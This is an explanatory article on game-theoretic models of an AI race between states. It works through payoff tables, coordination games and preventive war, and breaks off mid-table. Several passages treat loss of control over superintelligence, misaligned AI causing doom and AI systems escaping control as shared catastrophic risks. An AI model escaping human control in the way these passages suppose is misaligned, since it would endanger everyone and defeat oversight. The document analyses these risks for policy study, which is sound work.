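# War, First Strikes and Destroyed Value in Game-Theoretic Models of the AI Race Between States

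## What a game-theoretic model of the AI race contains

An AI race between states is a competition to be the first to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly the human level, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far above it. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this as one sign that Washington believes a race is under way, though they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see three dangers in racing: the rival may come out ahead, the contest may trigger a war,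 and people may lose control of the AI they build. Losing to a rival only changes who collects the gains, but a war or a loss of control can destroy them. A model that leaves out this destruction can reach very different conclusions from one that includes it.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Strategists began using it early in the nuclear age. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Root (2026) proposes using it for AGI too. A game-theoretic model needs players, a set of choices for each player, a payoff for every combination of choices, and a test of which combinations are stable.

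### Players and choices

The usual model has two players. Many other states have an interest in AI, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defends this simplification on the grounds that ASI would require an immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent.

It is less obvious that the players should be states, since private companies build the leading American systems. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this matters less than it seems, because the US government can buy strategic capabilities from companies and may become more entangled with them, and because rivals may assume close links even where few exist. They note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. This argument is more convincing about how rivals see the United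 States than about whether Washington could make its companies slow down. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), describes the government's influence over the private sector as limited.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that governments direct their firms. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to managing risk. They choose once, at the same time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the choice is instead between racing and a temporary halt for safety, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

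The labels "pause" and "race" are convenient for the two options in both cases, but the cautious option does not always mean stopping. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country at the baseline pace is still building AGI and may finish first.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, all things counted. Abraham and colleagues need only four quantities to fill in their game:

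- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first. It covers the benefits of building the technology and of using it, discounted for time and uncertainty.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country wins when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
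- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

These numbers are assumptions, and a model's conclusions can depend on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a state the same payoff for decisive defeat by a rival as for nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper lists this among its most important limitations, because states would probably rather lose to other humans than to machines. If defeat is treated as less bad than catastrophe, racing becomes somewhat more attractive in some cases, particularly when the probability of catastrophe is low. Roussel and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the loss from catastrophe exceed the whole value of winning.

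The standard test of stability is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather have company than sit alone at their favourite. Both friends going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and when there are several, knowing them is not enough to predict which one the players will reach.

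### A race for a fixed prize

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. A game over a fixed prize, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, has the same structure, because subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change anyone's choices.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that builds it first and nothing to the other. A state that races alone has a 70 percent chance of winning, and racing does no damage. In the notation above, *A* = 100, *B* = 0, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 0. (This is a limiting case, since Abraham and colleagues set both *B* and *c* above zero.) The expected payoffs, with State 1's first in each pair, are:

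| | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **State 1 races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If State 2 pauses, State 1 gets 50 by pausing and 70 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 30 by pausing and 50 by racing. State 1 therefore gains 20 points by racing, whatever State 2 does. State 2 has the same payoffs, so both states race, and this is the only Nash equilibrium.

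Neither state in this game would gain from an agreement to pause, whereas both sides are usually said to gain from ending an arms race. Each expects 50 whether both race or both pause. The payoffs in every cell of the table add up to 100, so mutual racing doesn't reduce the pair's total. An agreement would also be risky, because a state that keeps it while the other cheats drops from 50 to 30.

The result changes if each state that races wastes even one point. Mutual racing then yields 49 each, so both states would prefer a mutual pause, which yields 50 each. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 69 instead of 50 if the other pauses and 49 instead of 30 if the other races.

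A fixed prize also rules out much ordinary diplomacy. Two states will strike a bargain only if both prefer it to what they would get without it. If their payoffs always total 100, no such bargain exists, because a state that moves from 50 to 55 pushes its rival down to 45. Threats of mutual harm fail for the same reason, since no action leaves both sides worse off. A state can still hurt its rival, but in a zero-sum game this always benefits the state, so it has no reason to hold back in return for good behaviour.

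The model can also let each side start a fight that leaves only 60 points to share, 30 for each. Both sides prefer a peaceful 50–50 split, which gives each of them 20 points more. Each side has the means to carry out a threat to fight, though it might not choose to. Scholars of war have long tried to explain why rational states sometimes fail to reach bargains that would avoid a fight.

### Two games in which restraint has value

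In models where racing can reduce the total value, two standard games come up repeatedly. The numbers in the next two tables only rank each state's outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it and added the story of two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

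| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a coordination game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

| Coordination game | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
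| **State 1 races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two tables differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. A state in the prisoner's dilemma most prefers to race while the other pauses, whereas a state in the coordination game most prefers that both pause. This matters a great deal for diplomacy because a state in a prisoner's dilemma will cheat even on a rival it trusts completely, but a state in a coordination game has no reason to cheat if it is confident that the rival will hold back. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, so mistrust can still lead both to race. In the model that Abraham and colleagues use, the top two outcomes swap places when the shared cost *c* is large enough relative to the advantage of racing.

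### Where the destruction comes from

The models take destroyed value from three sources.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could make war more likely. Automated weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so each of two governments can believe it would win. Secret cyberattacks may also have weakened one side without its knowledge.

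An attack on a rival's AI programme can stop well short of war. The possible targets Mueller lists include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models and the people who build or finance them. An attacker might use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. Some of these methods are cheap and hard to trace, which makes them harder to deter than an invasion. In the first of Root's games, both sides sabotage each other in equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

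The third source is a catastrophe that hits both sides, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system. Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost because an uncontrolled ASI threatens both its developer and the rival. Abraham and colleagues define this cost more broadly, and their *c* can include new biological weapons in the hands of non-experts and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict.

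As the last item shows, much depends on how a modeller represents war. When war is included in *c*, it is a hazard of fast development, and no government decides to start one. If an attack is instead a choice open to the players, a state can threaten it, carry it out or give it up in a bargain. The harm can also be uneven, since missiles that destroy one country's data centres may do little damage to the attacker if the victim does not retaliate, while neither side can expect to escape a loss of control over ASI.

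### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. It launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. *Striking First*, a RAND study (Mueller, Castillo et al., 2006), describes prevention as wanting to fight sooner instead of later, and preemption as wanting to strike first instead of second.

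Their main example of preemption is the Six-Day War of 1967, which they regard as perhaps the only clear case in a century. Israel struck Egypt and then Syria to forestall an attack by its neighbours. Germany in 1914 acted partly from preventive motives. Its leaders overestimated Russia's industrial growth and believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, which helped bring on the war. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one.

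Real cases can be hard to classify. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the danger it feared was years away, but it believed it would soon lose the chance to act.

Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. The obvious attacker is a laggard that fears for its survival if the leader reaches AGI first. The leader may also have a motive. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. In the AI literature, "preemption" doesn't always mean an attack. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses it to mean deploying AI before the rival does.

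### How much the winner gets

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In the fixed-prize example it corresponds to the 100–0 split. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), believers expect AI to provide one through new weapons of mass destruction, defences that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and cyberattacks that stop it from retaliating.

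Researchers disagree about whether any of this is feasible. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that mutual nuclear vulnerability would survive AGI. A threatened state can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, randomise its plans, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. The attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions.

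AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues the opposite. It claims that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a weaker state could not build countermeasures fast enough to keep its deterrent credible. Much of the disagreement is about how much time the weaker state would have. Fearon's countermeasures are plausible if it has years to put them in place, but much less so if the leader can build several times faster.

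A smaller advantage weakens the incentive to race. Suppose the winner gets 60 of the 100 points and the loser gets 40. A state that races alone now expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, so its gain over a mutual pause falls from 20 points to 4. But governments will act on the split they expect, which may be wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this will race as if it stood to gain 20 points, even if the true gain is 4.

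## Race models built around winning

In the simplest models of the AI race, a state cares only about how its own AI compares with its rival's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give State 1 the payoff

*U*₁ = *m*₁ − ψ*m*₂

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two states' AI capabilities. The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) is how much State 1 minds each unit of its rival's capability. State 2's payoff has the same form with the capabilities swapped.

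Catalini and colleagues argue that a state that pauses alone to work on safety falls behind. If safety work slows progress, both states therefore cut it to the lowest level they can live with. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but whether the label fits depends on ψ. Suppose a state that pauses has a capability of 10 and a state that races has 12. State 1's payoffs are then:

| | Both pause | Both race | Only State 1 races | Only State 1 pauses |
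|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ψ = 0.5** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| **ψ = 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **ψ = 1.5** | −5 | −6 | −3 | −8 |

Racing gives State 1 two points more than pausing in every row, whatever State 2 does, so ψ doesn't affect its choice. ψ only affects whether the two states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. At ψ = 1, their payoffs always add up to zero. If both slow down by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and neither gains, as in the 100-point example. Below 1, both prefer a mutual race because they value capability for its own sake. They have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1.

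Catalini and colleagues' warning doesn't require such a high value, because they judge the race by the harm unsafe AI would do to the world. But because they consider defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one, they leave that harm out of *U*, and the states in the model ignore it. This is a strong assumption, since a government that expected to suffer from misaligned AI would presumably give the danger some weight.

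### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the danger into the competitors' own payoffs. Roussel and colleagues credit this report, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with the first formal account of a race to the bottom on the way to superintelligence. The competitors are "teams", which could be companies or states. Four quantities describe the race:

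- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- The score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds AI first, so every precaution costs a team ground in the race.
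- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team gets 1 if it builds AI successfully and 1 − *e* if a rival does. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

The name "enmity" is slightly misleading. Only three outcomes matter to a team, so *e* is the harm from losing divided by the harm from disaster, both measured relative to a successful win. An enmity of 0.1 means that a team considers disaster ten times as bad as defeat, which could be true of friendly or hostile rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* in effect sets enmity at 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

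Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the laggard, and enmity is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader wins and gets a payoff of 1, while the laggard gets 0.5. But the laggard can then cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. The leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this.

How far must it go? If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − 0.3, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.5 × *s*. The two are equal at *s* = 0.6, and at or below that level the laggard has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore settles at 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. The laggard's own safety is 0.3, which brings the two scores level, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. (A tie goes to the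 more capable team.)

In general, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The same two teams would face a 70 percent chance of disaster if enmity were 1, and none if it were 0.3 or less.

The race is no longer zero-sum. At an enmity of 0.5, the two teams expect payoffs of 0.6 and 0.3, but they would get 1 and 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both would gain from a binding promise to be careful, but neither can trust the other to keep an ordinary one. At an enmity of 1, this common interest disappears because the laggard gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster.

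### What makes this race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. They did so for three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1, which means that abandoning all precautions is worth as much in the race as the whole distance between the weakest and the strongest possible team:

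| | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| **Every team knows all capabilities** | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk because it makes losing less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

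Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. This effect dominates once capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

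Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and two teams that learn they are close have a reason to undercut each other. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on enmity and μ. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities. At an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42 percent if they know each other's capabilities and 33 percent if each knows only its own. A rule that rivals should always be open about their progress, or always secretive, would therefore be wrong in some of these races.

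Each team in this model chooses only how careful to be. It cannot attack a rival, and it gains nothing by refusing to compete, because another team would build AI anyway. Some later models include the option to pause.

### When states can wait

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has two states compete over many periods and learn as they go. Each payoff is one point lower than in the earlier model: 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for both sides after a disaster. Enmity, *e*, stays below 1 on the grounds that leaders would rather see a rival dominate the world than have both countries destroyed.

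Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. It can instead deploy a weaker, safer version one level below its knowledge. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so waiting can be the better choice.

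Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3, a leader one level ahead, and the equilibrium with the least overall risk. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it whatever their position. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and both deploy only the cautious version if the laggard catches up. If researchers cut the chance of disaster from 21 percent to 16, each deployment becomes safer, but both states rush to deploy and the total risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements are certain to reduce the total risk only once the technology is safe enough for both states to use its most powerful version at every stage.

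A state's position in the race also matters, though being close to a rival is not always the most dangerous position. Imagine that the states are level and both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −*e*/2. One of them now considers deploying a cautious version. Let *d* be the chance that this causes a disaster and *p* the chance that it settles the race one way or the other, so that the state wins with probability *p* − *d*. A win improves its payoff by *e*/2 and a disaster worsens it by 1 − *e*/2. Its expected gain is

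(*p* − *d*) × *e*/2 − *d* × (1 − *e*/2) = *pe*/2 − *d*

The state breaks the calm if *pe* is greater than 2*d*. If *d* is 1 percent and *p* is 40 percent, any enmity (*e*) above 0.05 is enough.

A laggard understands the technology less well, so the same chance of winning comes with a higher risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, that risk is 11 percent for the laggard and 1 percent for a state that has caught up. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits, and the danger begins when it catches up. But if enmity is high and its weaker technology still gives it a good chance of winning, the laggard accepts the 11 percent risk, and the race becomes safer when it catches up. A leader facing such a laggard may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

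This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose leader takes the most risk when the laggard is right behind it. The difference is that their teams can't wait for a safer technology, while a state that has caught up in the newer model can be more careful without giving up its chance of winning. So it matters how much a real government could gain by waiting, and the assumption that the third level is completely safe makes waiting look attractive. Stafford and colleagues removed that assumption as a check and found largely similar results.

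They warn against using these results to decide whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away. Reducing enmity is advice that holds across their model, because it never increases the risk. The length of a race can matter as well. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses a different kind of model, developers who ignore safety dominate when the final prize is near, unless a setback is very likely.

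### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, return to the older model and change how a lead turns into victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a "decisiveness" parameter, *m* (not the capability *m* above), so that a state with net performance *k*₁ beats one with *k*₂ with probability

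e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 50. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by skimping on safety, so risk usually rises with *m*.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and less dangerous when *m* is below 6. When progress is uncertain, openness mostly helps, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. But near the finish, openness can show two states that they are almost tied.

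Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviets had 4. Credible openness might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed Washington how close the space race was and led it to speed up. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were chosen to fit it. Decisiveness also can't be measured directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from the certainty that officials and scientists expressed.

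### What these models leave out

A state cannot sabotage its rival's programme in any of these races. Stafford and colleagues mention a cyberattack on another power's financial institutions, but as a way of using the new technology to win.

These models also do not treat war as a decision. Stafford and colleagues count nuclear war among their disasters, but it happens by accident when a state deploys AI too early, and it harms both sides equally. A government never weighs the harm of fighting against the harm of losing the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, citing Fearon's work, that rivals may attack to stop a shift in power, but they concentrate on the dangers of the technology itself.

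They also reject modelling the race as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner's reward may be too large and sudden. *The IAEA Solution*, a companion to Stafford and colleagues' model, does allow a bargain in which a laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

These omissions matter most for a desperate laggard. With an enmity of 1, the laggard in the two-team example expects a payoff of 0 from the race, the same as from a disaster. If it could attack the leader, even a ruinous war would leave it no worse off by its own measure.

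## How a shared loss can turn the race into a coordination problem

In Abraham and colleagues' game, both countries bear a cost *c* if either accelerates, and war is one of the dangers this cost represents. Rendall and colleagues expect, for example, that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

The simplest way to read *c* is as an expected loss. If each country would lose 300 points in a war and racing makes war 10 percentage points more likely, *c* is 30.

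### When the loss is large enough

As before, the winner gets *A*, the loser gets *B*, and a state that pauses while its rival races wins with probability *x*.

If the rival pauses, a state expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* from pausing too, and (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* from racing. By racing it therefore gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The first part of this formula, *T*, is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. Racing against a cautious rival is worthwhile only if *T* is greater than *c*.

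If the rival races, both states bear the shared cost *c* whether or not the other state races too. That state then expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* from pausing and 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* from racing. The cost cancels out, and racing is better by *T*.

In the 100-point example, *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.3, so *T* is 0.2 × 100 = 20. State 1's payoffs are below, and State 2's are the mirror image:

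| | Both pause | Both race | Only State 1 races | Only State 1 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 10** | 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| ***c* = 30** | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| ***c* = 100** | 50 | −50 | −30 | −70 |

With a cost of 10, State 1 does better by racing no matter what State 2 does, but both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, State 1 gets 50 by joining a pause and only 40 by breaking it, so a mutual pause is an equilibrium. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, because a state that stops racing while the other continues drops from 20 to 0. The game is then a coordination game, and it remains one with a cost of 100.

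For this to happen, the loss only has to exceed *T*, not the prize. *T* is small when racing adds little to the chance of winning or when the loser still does well. If the winner got 60 points and the loser 40, *T* would be 4, and a loss of 5 would be enough. Root uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation in a game that starts as a prisoner's dilemma.

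Governments that expect a decisive strategic advantage will put *T* much higher. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such a race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, racing raises the risk of war between great powers. The paper concludes that the race is a coordination game.

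Whether this follows depends on how fast the danger grows with the prize. If *c* is always a fixed fraction of *A* − *B*, the size of the prize cancels out of the comparison, and with *x* at 0.3 the race is a coordination game whenever that fraction is above 20 percent. If the danger grows more slowly than the prize, a large enough prize makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again. Abraham and colleagues keep *c* independent of *A* and *B*, and list this among the assumptions that could change their results.

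### How sure a state must be of its rival

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much a state must trust its rival before pausing becomes its best choice, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Racing always brings a gain of *T*. It brings an additional cost of *c* only if the rival pauses, since otherwise the loss is coming anyway. The expected cost of racing is therefore *p* × *c*, and a state should pause if

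*p* > *T* / *c*

With *T* at 20 and a cost of 30, a state must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back for pausing to yield as much as racing. At exactly two thirds, both yield about 33 points. With a cost of 100, the state needs to be only one-fifth sure.

Crossing the threshold therefore does not make restraint likely. At a shared loss of 21, the game is already a coordination game and a mutual pause is stable, but a state should pause only if it is more than 95 percent sure that its rival will too. The required confidence falls as the loss grows. A state that thinks its rival equally likely to pause or race should pause only when the loss passes 40, twice *T*.

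But the required confidence never falls to zero. A state that is certain its rival will race should race too, whether *c* is 30 or 3,000, because in this game its own restraint prevents none of the damage. Abraham and colleagues conclude that states need ways to verify each other's restraint, and show that repeated choices can make cooperation easier. In Tan's model of a race over when to deploy, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

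### How likely does doom have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models a race in which both states get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. A state that builds alone wins *W* if its AI is aligned, meaning that its goals fit those of its makers. If the AI is misaligned, both states get a negative doom payoff, *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI affects the payoffs.

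Suppose the rival pauses and the probability of doom is *q*. Building yields (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. Pausing yields 0, so a mutual pause is stable when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers 10 percent conservative, since doom would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

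The loser's payoff does not appear in this formula, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is the author's main reply to the argument that the United States must race because China would otherwise win. The loser's payoff does matter in Abraham and colleagues' game, because someone builds AGI even if both sides are cautious, and a state that pauses may still lose. Which model fits depends on whether an agreement would prevent superintelligence or only slow its development.

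Fear of losing still matters in the essay's game, because the more a state fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice. With *W* = 1, *D* = −9 and a 20 percent chance of doom, pausing beats building by 1 point if the rival pauses. If the rival builds, building beats pausing by 0.8 × (*W* − *L*)/2, where *L* is the loser's payoff. If *L* is −1, a state should pause when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If it regards losing as three times as bad, with *L* at −3, it needs to be more than 62 percent sure.

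The other weak point is the assumed ratio between the harm of doom and the benefit of victory. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. Such a leader could value winning as highly as avoiding doom, which would bring the threshold back to 50 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. Their estimates are relevant to a race between companies, but the race between states depends on what governments believe.

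### Are two racers more dangerous than one?

In the game with a fixed *c*, a state may as well race against a racing rival because the second racer does no further harm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests this assumption in a game where each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each process does expected damage *r* to both players.

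If the damage adds up, two processes cost each player 2*r*. There are three cases:

- When *r* is below one half, both players start and both are better off for it.
- When *r* is between one half and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *r* at three quarters, both start and each ends up with −0.5, though both could have had 0.
- When *r* is above 1, a player loses more than it gains by starting, whatever the other does, so neither starts.

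A coordination game never arises here, but it does if two processes are exactly as dangerous as one. A player then gets 1 − *r* by starting, whether or not the other starts. With *r* at 1.5, both holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both starting, because a player who holds back alone suffers the full damage without the benefit.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either neighbour will burn down the whole house. A neighbour living there alone would never take the risk, but one who expects the other to light candles anyway might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy and suggests that people could only have drifted into it, for example if both had always lit tiny, harmless candles and the shops then sold only large ones. Similarly, AI companies and governments may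 expect everyone to push ahead because everyone always has.

Conitzer thinks that the right model probably lies somewhere between the two extremes. The same adjustment fits Abraham and colleagues' game. Let *d* be the extra loss that each state suffers when a second one starts racing. Racing against a racing rival now gains a state *T* − *d*, so it stops paying once *d* reaches 20 in the 100-point example. With *c* at 30:

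| Extra loss from a second racer (*d*) | State 1's payoff if both race | State 1's payoff if only it pauses | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| **15** | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| **30** | −10 | 0 | none |

In the last row, the damage adds up fully, and each state pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do, so the two no longer need to coordinate. The LessWrong essayist makes the same point in a reply to a reader, writing that if the loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, a mutual pause becomes the only equilibrium over the upper part of the range of probabilities.

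The size of *d* depends on where the danger comes from. Two AI systems that can each escape control through separate accidents are nearly twice as dangerous as one. If each has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 28 percent. But if the danger comes from a flaw common to all systems built with current methods, a second system adds little. It is harder to say how much a second racing country adds to the risk of war, because one country racing alone may alarm its rival enough to cause a crisis, or the crisis may come only when both are close to the finish.

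### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The states have been equal so far, but Roussel and colleagues give one of them a lead. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe both states lose *C*, which can exceed the value of winning. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

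Racing is also worth 0.15 units of capability. With a lead of Δ, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

if both states make the same choice. If only the laggard races, Δ falls by 0.15, and if only the leader races, it rises by 0.15. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. In the formula it determines how reliably a lead turns into victory, so it is the inverse of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's decisiveness.

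As *C* grows, the equilibrium changes. Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds": Preemption, where both race; Trust, where the game is a coordination game; Subversion, where only the laggard races; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. (Preemption does not involve an attack here.) With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and σ at 0.1, their formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| | The states are level | One state leads by 0.2 |
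|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| **Subversion** | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The case in which the leader pauses alone is the most surprising. Take a lead of 0.2 and a catastrophe that costs 2, or twice the value of winning. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
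|---|---|---|
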